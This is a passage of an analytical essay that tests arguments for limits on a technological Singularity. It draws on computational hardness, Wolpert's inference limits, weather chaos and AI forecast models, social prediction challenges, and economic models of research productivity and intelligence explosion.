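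Walsh anticipated this reply. He wrote that there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics", and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find approximate answers to some classes of problem. He gave no example, but computer scientists have found many. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* explains that they have good approximation methods for some intractable problems and have proved that none exist for others.

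For many important problems, the answer depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a network of points joined by lines, where each point must be given a colour from a fixed list. Each line has its own rule, which permits exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. If one starting colour leads to a contradiction, a computer can try another.

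The easy method fails if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, because a single bad rule can spoil everything that follows from it. Khot conjectured that in that case, with enough colours to choose from, finding a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules is NP-hard, meaning that a quick method would also solve SAT quickly and so can't exist if P ≠ NP. He conjectured the same for 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on, with longer lists of colours.

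The conjecture has consequences for many other problems. One is Max-Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a quick method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number. If Khot was right and P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee a noticeably higher percentage.

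In *2 to 2 Exposition*, Khot recalled that most researchers were sceptical of his Unique Games Conjecture until a proof of a closely related conjecture changed their minds. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) described that work as halfway to a proof of Khot's conjecture.

Two further results appeared in the autumn of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an expert on the Unique Games Conjecture at MIT, heard rumours on 11 September of an OpenAI proof, and that he and two colleagues hurried to publish a major result of their own. Their paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026), proves the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, not the Unique Games Conjecture. In 4-to-1 games, a colour at one end of a line can leave up to four choices at the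 other. With these looser rules, the problem is NP-hard even when some colouring obeys every rule.

In ordinary colouring, the only rule is that neighbouring points must have different colours. Their result implies that even if we know three colours are enough for a network, finding a valid colouring is still NP-hard when we can use ten colours, a million, or any other fixed number.

OpenAI released its claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with hundreds of other mathematical results. Aaronson wrote the next day that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, although nobody appeared to have understood it yet. His confidence came from a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, the Lean version covers the full statement of the conjecture.

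A Lean check is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the accompanying paper explains why. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean code. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution.

Walsh was therefore right that approximation has limits, and they are stricter than many experts expected. But these limits also concern the worst case. Although no one can guarantee more than 87.8% on every network, an engineer may still get very close to 100% on the networks they work with.

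### Predicting a universe from the inside

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), David Wolpert, then a researcher at NASA, applied reasoning like Turing's to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the entire future. Wolpert proved that no intellect inside a universe could do this without error, even if the universe were deterministic.

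An inference device is any part of the universe that someone can set up to address a yes-or-no question and that ends up in a state meaning "yes" or "no". The setup and the answer are both events in the history of the universe. A device can infer something only if, for each such question about it, some setup guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert assumed nothing about the laws of physics or about the device's speed and memory.

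If the device is set up to predict whether its own answer will be "no", its prediction will be wrong either way. A "yes" is wrong because the device did not answer "no", and a "no" is wrong because it did. So for every device there is at least one fact that it cannot infer.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's answers, as long as people can choose their setups independently. If they could, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which cannot both happen.

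Wolpert's result applies to every reasoner inside the universe it is trying to predict, because the reasoner's own answers are among the events it would have to predict. The result would not apply to an observer outside the universe. It also doesn't prevent very accurate predictions of things the reasoner's answers don't affect. For example, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because their predictions don't affect the Moon's orbit.

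### Whether the Singularity needs the missing knowledge

The theorems of Turing, Gödel and Wolpert easily pass the first three tests for an argument from limits. Each theorem specifies exactly what is out of reach, has a proof that shows why, and applies to machines as well as people. The argument from intractability does almost as well, although it assumes that P ≠ NP. The fourth test, whether the Singularity needs the missing knowledge, is the difficult one for a critic.

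Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but he points out that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Finding the best possible layout for a computer chip, for example, is intractable in general, but engineers have always settled for good layouts. The growth in computing that Kurzweil charts came from chips designed this way.

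A critic could reply that self-improvement is different, because a machine that redesigns itself must tell whether the new design is better. Henry Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s, proving that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no machine can correctly judge every possible successor, but a self-improving machine doesn't have to. It can limit itself to designs it can analyse, or build several and test them, as human engineers do. Testing sometimes misses faults, which could make self-improvement slower or more dangerous but would not make it impossible.

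Intractability would pass the fourth test if building a human-level mind were itself an intractable problem, as some cognitive scientists claim. Otherwise it limits people and machines alike, and people invented computers without being able to solve the worst cases of SAT.

### How far the ceiling is above us

The fifth test is whether the limit is low enough to matter. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far above it. He suggests that intelligence may have limits like Dunbar's number, which he gives as an example of a limit that emerges in a complex system. Dunbar's number is an estimate, based on the relation between brain size and group size in primates, that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. The example gives his argument little support, because if the number depends on brain size, a larger brain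 would have a higher limit.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit how intelligent anything can be, but argued that humans are probably not near that limit. Evolution produced human intelligence only recently, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop at or near the highest level possible.

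The brain's biological limits make this coincidence look even less likely. A human brain has to pass through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, about three million times slower than light. These restrictions would not apply to a machine. Walsh himself says that the physical limits on an electronic machine are likely to be much higher than those on a brain.

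Chalmers therefore has the better argument about whether there is room above us, but he does not show how much. Yampolskiy doesn't either. He says that the limits "may be" far beyond anything machines could reach in practice, and he calls the question open. (He also speculates that the constants of physics might change quickly enough to move the limits, which is a weak basis for a forecast.)

Games provide some evidence, although they are much simpler than research. Yampolskiy mentions draughts, or checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, so no future player can improve on their program's results. The best human players had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest, lost fewer than ten serious games in more than forty years. But in chess and Go, computers now easily beat every human player, so people were still far from perfect play after centuries of study. Designing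 intelligent machines is more open-ended than either game and probably leaves at least as much room for improvement, though nobody has measured how much.

Even a low limit on machine reasoning might not prevent a singularity. Suppose no machine could ever reason better than the best human scientists. A machine that reasoned equally well but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owners could run many copies of it. If thinking is what holds research back, unaided people would soon be unable to follow the results, which is how Kurzweil defines the Singularity. Walsh objects to arguments from speed because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. That is a good reason to distinguish speed from intelligence, but the machines supposed here would already be able to do the research.

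## Whether unpredictable systems put minds and societies out of reach

Turing's and Wolpert's theorems show that nobody can calculate certain things even with perfect data. A more familiar limit is that in some systems, tiny errors in what we know about the present grow until a forecast is no better than a guess. Horgan counts this among the limits that scientists themselves have discovered. Other critics argue that it puts human society, or the mind, beyond the reach of any machine.

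### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. An example is a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end. Its motion follows exact laws and involves no chance, but someone who releases it twice from what looks like the same position will see it move quite differently within seconds.

Small errors in a chaotic system typically grow by a constant factor per unit of time. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *L*. If the initial error is *E*, the forecast lasts for 2 × log₂(*L*/*E*) days. An initial error of one hundredth of *L* gives about 13.3 days. Halving that error adds two days, and cutting it a thousandfold adds about 20. To forecast 100 days ahead, we would need initial measurements about ten trillion times as accurate.

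Ordinary chaos therefore puts no future date out of reach in principle, but every two extra days of forecast require us to double our accuracy again. Even with exponential progress, such as instruments becoming twice as accurate every year, forecasts would lengthen by only two days a year.

### A horizon that better data cannot move

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the stronger claim that in some systems forecasts fail after a fixed time, however small the initial error, unless it is zero. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. An error in the position of a storm system doubles in about three days, an error in a single cloud sooner, and an error in an eddy below the cloud sooner still. Errors in the small motions then spread to the larger ones.

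Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the argument with a sum. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model with perfect observations can forecast storms 7 days ahead, and a bigger computer then allows boxes half the size. The new model includes smaller motions, and if their errors grow twice as fast, it extends the forecast by only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. The total, 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), never exceeds 14 days however often the boxes are halved.

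The horizon stays finite only if each gain is sufficiently smaller than the last. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that whether the gains shrink enough depends on how energy is distributed among motions of different sizes. With the distribution Lorenz considered realistic for the atmosphere, each halving adds about 63% as much time as the one before, so the total is finite. If small motions had much less energy, the gains would stop shrinking and there would be no fixed horizon. The horizon would also disappear if a model could represent motions so small that friction smooths them out, but Leung and colleagues consider this practically impossible.

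Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has such a horizon. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, called it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow imply one. Their evidence came from simulations and the record of actual forecasts. OpenAI's proof that these equations can break down concerns a related question, but a breakdown from one special starting state would not show how quickly forecasts of ordinary weather fail.

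In a 1972 talk, reprinted as *The Butterfly Effect*, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Roger Pielke and two colleagues answer in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that it could not, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. This hardly weakens Lorenz's argument, because he considered it more significant that whole thunderstorms can go undetected between weather stations.

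### Thirty days with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of the forecast horizon, about two weeks, to a 1966 report that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz's own model gave slightly more than two weeks, and recent simulations have given 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 for the tropics. The two-week estimate came from a mechanism that other researchers could test, the growth of errors. It could not have come from forecasters' past failures, because forecasts in the 1960s fell far short of two weeks.

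Vonich and Hakim tested it with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in records of the atmosphere.

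The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers fitted the conditions to 32 days of later weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard for large-scale pressure patterns, and they still showed statistically significant skill at 33 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the weather up to a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist. They take this as evidence that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least that long, and suggest that errors in small motions may affect large ones only weakly. If so, Lorenz's argument fails at the step where small errors spread to larger motions.

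But the adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, its error at four days fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the difference may be technical. For example, GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them.

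An earlier experiment gives another reason for caution. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. They ran each model many times from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. In some runs the differences were as large as the present uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in others a thousand times smaller.

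The two models mostly agreed when the runs started with the larger differences. With the tiny ones, the ICON runs separated very quickly at first, as Lorenz's argument implies, but the Pangu-Weather runs separated about as slowly as they had with the larger ones. After three days, the energy of the differences between runs was five orders of magnitude lower in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. Someone who relied on the AI model would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Palmer's explanation is that small-scale errors in the records used to train these models are already as large as they can be, so the records contain no examples of a tiny error growing rapidly.

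### What later experiments found

Three studies from 2026 help explain these results. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so an improvement doesn't show whether the original error came from the record of the weather or from the model.

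They then tried to separate the two by accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the unrestricted adjustments had, to a considerable extent, been correcting GraphCast's own faults.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI weather models are accurate and lack the butterfly effect for the same reason. Their training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without the errors that grow in them. The researchers tested this with Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As they went from the longest step to the shortest, tiny errors grew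 in a way closer to what Lorenz expected, while the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread realistically to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. This evidence is limited because the researchers used only one starting date. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models also began with errors that had already stopped growing, so the clearest failure was in the fourth, NeuralGCM.

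These experiments don't refute Lorenz's mechanism, but they make the figure of two weeks less certain. When Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, GraphCast followed the large-scale patterns for about a month. But errors in GraphCast double about once a day after the first few days, so a tiny change in the starting values can greatly alter a forecast. The researchers could adjust millions of these values and already knew what weather had followed, so they may have made the forecasts match it without finding the true state of the atmosphere. A skilful 30-day forecast made without hindsight would be much better evidence that weather can be predicted beyond two weeks.

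Forecasts can also improve further before they reach Lorenz's horizon. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large-scale patterns may often limit forecasts more than errors that spread from the smallest motions. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would become the main limit only when initial errors fell to 10–20% of their present level.

Weather is therefore a good model for a critic arguing for a limit to knowledge. The critic can specify what can't be predicted, the weather on a given distant day, and give a reason that would apply to every forecaster, human or machine. Researchers still disagree about how far ahead the limit lies, and the limit restricts less than people might expect. An engineer planning a wind farm needs to know how strongly the wind usually blows, but doesn't need a forecast for a particular afternoon.

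### Six outcomes in children's lives

Nobody has equations for a human life or has measured how fast errors in predicting one grow, so critics who think lives are unpredictable must rely mainly on attempts to predict them. One of the most careful attempts was the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020.

The organisers used a long-running study of about 4,200 American families with children born around 2000. They gave research teams nearly 13,000 variables from surveys and home visits between the child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at fifteen:

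- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household suffered
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

Half the families' outcomes were available for training, and the organisers kept the others back to score the predictions.

Of the teams that entered, 160 submitted valid predictions, many using modern machine learning. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with always predicting the average, a score of 0.2 means that typical errors were only about 11% smaller, and a score of 0.05 means that they were less than 3% smaller.

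The extra data and complicated methods also helped very little. The organisers built a simple model that did almost as well as the best entries using only four variables, three describing the mother at the child's birth and one from the survey at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the teams tended to be wrong about the same families.

We cannot tell from the scores alone why the predictions failed so badly. To find out, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including some of the organisers, later interviewed 40 of the families, and they published their explanation in 2024. Some of the error was irreducible, meaning that no method could have removed it with the data provided. A family's life could change between the last survey and the child's fifteenth birthday, and the surveys had missed some things that mattered, such as help from a particular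 relative or neighbour. Other error arose because the teams had data on only about 2,100 families, too few to learn the patterns among thousands of variables.

More families would reduce the second kind of error, and better or later surveys would reduce some of the first. A Danish team led by Sune Lehmann has tried the approach on a much larger scale, using health and work records for several million people. In 2023 it reported about 78% accuracy in predicting which members of a middle-aged group would die within four years, in a sample where half of them did. This shows that the American teams' scores are not a general limit on how well lives can be predicted. But death is a different outcome from school grades or eviction, so the result doesn't establish that those teams could have done much better with more data.

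### Whether machines can outdo trained forecasters

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that political forecasting leaves machines much less room for improvement than chess did. They think that much of what decides an election is unavoidably uncertain, and that trained people already forecast almost as well as anyone could. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple automated tools.

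A short calculation shows how this could be true even of an extremely intelligent machine. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could obtain, an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who gives it a probability *q* has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + (*q* − 0.7)². That is 0.21 for a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, 0.22 for someone who says 60%, and 0.25 for someone who knows nothing and says 50%. No amount of intelligence can get the expected score below 0.21, and an ordinary good forecaster is already close to it.

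It is still unclear how close people are to the minimum on real questions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of forecasts by people and language models. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated the trend to estimate that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

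Competitions suggest that AI systems have been catching up with human forecasters. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs a seasonal cup for hundreds of people and some automated systems. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system reportedly won one of these cups in 2026.

If the report is right, machines can compete with good human forecasters. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not be much better than trained people. First place in one tournament is a poor measure of the size of the advantage, and luck has a large effect on who wins when hundreds of entrants forecast a limited number of questions. The cup's scoring also rewards updating every forecast whenever news arrives, which a machine can do but most volunteers have no time for. The best comparison would be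 with organised teams of superforecasters over many tournaments. If the machines' lead kept growing, that would show that people had not been near the minimum possible error.

The minimum uncertainty in a forecast can change because it depends on what information anyone can obtain. Weather forecasters have extended useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade, partly by collecting better data. A machine that read every local newspaper and court record might similarly reduce the uncertainty about an election, even if its judgment were no better than a human forecaster's.

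Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a superintelligent machine could still design computers, because that does not require foreseeing elections. It would just be a less formidable political strategist than some people imagine. Their claim raises a different problem for Kurzweil, because his prediction of the Singularity is a forecast about society two decades ahead. He would answer, as he does with his example of a gas, that the overall trend in computing is much easier to predict than individual events. That may be true of the price of computing, but it is harder to believe of all the developments leading to the Singularity in 2045, which also depend on discoveries, investment and politics. The same uncertainty applies equally to confident predictions that the Singularity will not happen by then.

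### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The most ambitious argument from unpredictable systems is that they make human-level machines impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that AI is useful for narrower tasks. Their argument, slightly shortened, is as follows.

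1. An artificial general intelligence would need to be at least comparable to human intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
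6. Therefore we cannot emulate them in software, and artificial general intelligence is impossible.

They extend the argument to the Singularity, which would require a machine that could engineer another machine more intelligent than itself. In the early stages, this machine would need to persuade people to help it. Only a general intelligence could do that, so they conclude that there will be no Singularity.

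For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system has parts that can change their nature, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and behaves in ways that depend on a context that never repeats exactly. Statistical methods assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that in such systems they often will not. One of their main examples is conversation, in which people continually say things that nobody has said before, in situations that no collection of past conversations fully covers.

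If every step of the argument were correct, it would establish a formidable limit. It specifies what is out of reach and why, and unlike McGinn's argument, it applies directly to machines. Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.

### Making a system without predicting it

Reviewers have objected mainly to the assumption that emulating a system requires predicting it. People can build a kind of system without being able to predict what any one example will do. A double pendulum, for example, is easy to build from rods and hinges, but nobody can predict where it will be a minute after its release.

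The same is true of software. In Selz and Craig's experiment, runs of ICON that began almost identically soon diverged. After a few weeks, at most one of two such runs could match the real weather, and probably neither would, but both would still contain realistic storms and fronts. Similarly, a program might think as human beings do without matching what any actual person would think next.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an intelligent machine, unlike a simulated storm, must give sensible answers and choose actions that work, so behaving in a generally brain-like way would not be enough. This is a fair point, but it means engineers need a machine that succeeds at tasks. They can measure its success and use the results to improve it without a model that predicts a brain.

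William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist whom Landgrebe and Smith thank in their book, made a related criticism in a 2024 review. He argued that they had shown at most that a perfect model of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They had not ruled out other kinds of theory, and an intelligent machine might not need a perfect model, since people manage without perfect knowledge of one another.

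AI weather forecasting is a problem for the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. The atmosphere is a complex system by most definitions, and Lorenz was among those who doubted that it could be forecast well by learning from past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 10^30 years of data. Current AI models learned from roughly 40 years of data and rival or beat conventional forecasts for up to ten days. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a close match to today's weather, so, like Comte's argument about the stars, it did not rule out other methods, such as neural networks.

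Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger for situations unlike any in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models do poorly on extremes more severe than any they were trained on. But people also make mistakes in unprecedented situations, and the argument works only if people and machines differ in a way that no future software could remove.

The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong for the same reason. Conservation of energy is a precise, extensively tested law, and no comparable law forbids mathematical models of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith support the premise that such models are impossible partly by pointing out that physicists as capable as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought the mathematical obstacles insurmountable, and that no solution is "even on the horizon". This part of their case is an appeal to past failure, although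 their account of complex systems goes further.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers must emulate the brain has also become harder to defend. The first edition contained a chapter on why machines would never master human language, and ChatGPT appeared a few months later. They kept their conclusion in the second edition, and they can still say that today's systems lack general intelligence as they define it. But these systems hold long conversations, and engineers built them without emulating a nervous system.

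AI companies already employ thousands of people to make the next system better than the last. The extended argument is therefore wrong to assume that a self-improving machine would have to begin by persuading reluctant people to help it.

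## Whether discovery becomes too costly to keep accelerating

AI companies have been hiring more researchers every year, and some critics would see that as a bad sign for Kurzweil's forecast. If each advance takes more work than the last, progress can slow even if nothing is unknowable. Such a slowdown would conflict directly with the law of accelerating returns, from which Kurzweil once inferred that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its early years. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) presents that estimate alongside a reply from two critics.

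### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay for MIT's *Technology Review*, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

Allen and Greaves argued that running existing programs faster would not produce a superhuman intelligence, so someone would have to write much smarter programs. They believed that programmers could do this only after scientists understood the foundations of human cognition, and scientists had barely started. Brain science would therefore have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and they saw no sign that it was doing so. Neuroscience advances in unpredictable jumps between long periods of slow laboratory work, and a new idea sometimes forces researchers to reconsider what they thought they had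 settled.

Allen and Greaves also proposed a reason why brain science would not speed up, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. The closer neuroscientists look at the brain, for example, the more variation they find among its cells and circuits.

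Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by scanning and copying a brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the essay's answer that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the engineer would also have to know how the parts work together. The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has the same shortcoming. Engineers could also try to build an intelligence from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought that AI research was also progressing slowly and was subject to the same brake.

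AI Impacts' outline of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, concludes that the argument's main claims are open questions. Allen's essay describes progress as slow and the remaining distance as long, but gives no figures for either. Even slow progress might cover a long distance by 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month with *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer critics who said that software was not progressing or that the brain was too complicated.

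*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints parts of both essays. Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered the first point with his comparison to a gas. He answered the second by saying that Allen was confusing one technology with the longer trend. Engineers in the 1950s reached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes, but as that limit approached they worked harder on a replacement, and computing kept getting cheaper.

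He also denied that software had stagnated. He cited a report to the US president on one production-planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Better algorithms alone therefore doubled the speed about once a year, although planners had chosen a kind of problem on which mathematicians had made unusually good progress.

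On the brain, Kurzweil repeated his argument from the size of the genome and estimated that the cortex has around a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms of similar design. He said he had never proposed simulating a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn what its modules do and use this as inspiration for AI, much of which had advanced without such help.

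That last remark is about the weakest step in Allen and Greaves's argument. Within days, Cannon objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that engineers can model systems they do not understand. Designers have since built language models without waiting for a science of cognition, which supports his objection.

Kurzweil replies that engineers under pressure found replacements for the vacuum tube, but he doesn't say how much more work each replacement took than the one before. A chart of falling computer prices doesn't show this either. If prices kept falling at a steady rate only because many more people were hired to do the work, the complexity brake was operating all along. Economists have since measured whether this happened.

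### Learning more before contributing

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones studied the effort needed to reach the frontier of a field. People are born knowing nothing, so if inventors must master existing knowledge before they can add to it, each generation has more to learn than the last. Inventors can spend longer in education, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on colleagues for knowledge outside their specialty.

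Jones found signs of both in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

Allen and Greaves's argument predicts these trends, but they have other possible causes. Teams may have grown partly because email and cheap travel made it easier to work together. The burden can also lighten when a new theory replaces a mass of separate facts. A chemist who knows the periodic table doesn't need to memorise every element's properties separately.

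### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured more directly how much research is needed for progress. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. To count researchers consistently, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

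Bloom and his colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed at around 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but achieving it in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. They found that research productivity also fell in medicine and in work to raise crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that it halves about every 13 years.

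The result depends on how progress is measured. Measured in percentages, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is as much progress as going from two billion to four billion. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher in 2014 would have been far more productive than one in 1971. Percentages are the right choice for judging Kurzweil's forecast, because he predicts exponential growth, but they are less suitable for judging whether researchers have become worse at finding useful things.

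Matching researchers to results is also difficult. Chip companies worked on speed, power consumption and reliability as well, which a count of transistors does not measure. For the whole economy, the usual measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot explain by the amount of labour and capital. It leaves out many benefits, such as free software, and it also changes for reasons unrelated to research.

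Output per researcher can fall even if ideas have not become harder to find. If 18 times as many people look for the same improvements, some will duplicate one another's work. If output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many produce about 4.2 times as much, so crowding alone cuts output per researcher by a factor of 4.2. Harder ideas would have to explain only the remaining factor of 4.2 in an 18-fold fall.

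### A model of the feedback

These two effects can be separated in an equation that economists often use. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because of crowding. The exponent *β* (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same effort produces 29% less growth each time technology doubles.

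With a fixed number of researchers and any *β* above zero, growth slows. Growth stayed steady in the chip industry because companies kept adding researchers, but they cannot add 7% more every year forever, since the world's population is growing far more slowly.

If machines do the research and research effort rises in proportion to *A*, we can replace *R* with *A* in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows if it is smaller.

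For example, if *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. The table shows the effect after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, when the first takes a year.

| *λ* | *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
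|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 75 years |
| 1 | 3 | 4.00 | about 350,000 years |

The model in the top row dates from 1985, when Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined machines whose efficiency doubles first in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that efficiency in this model becomes infinite after four years. No real machine could reach infinite efficiency, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

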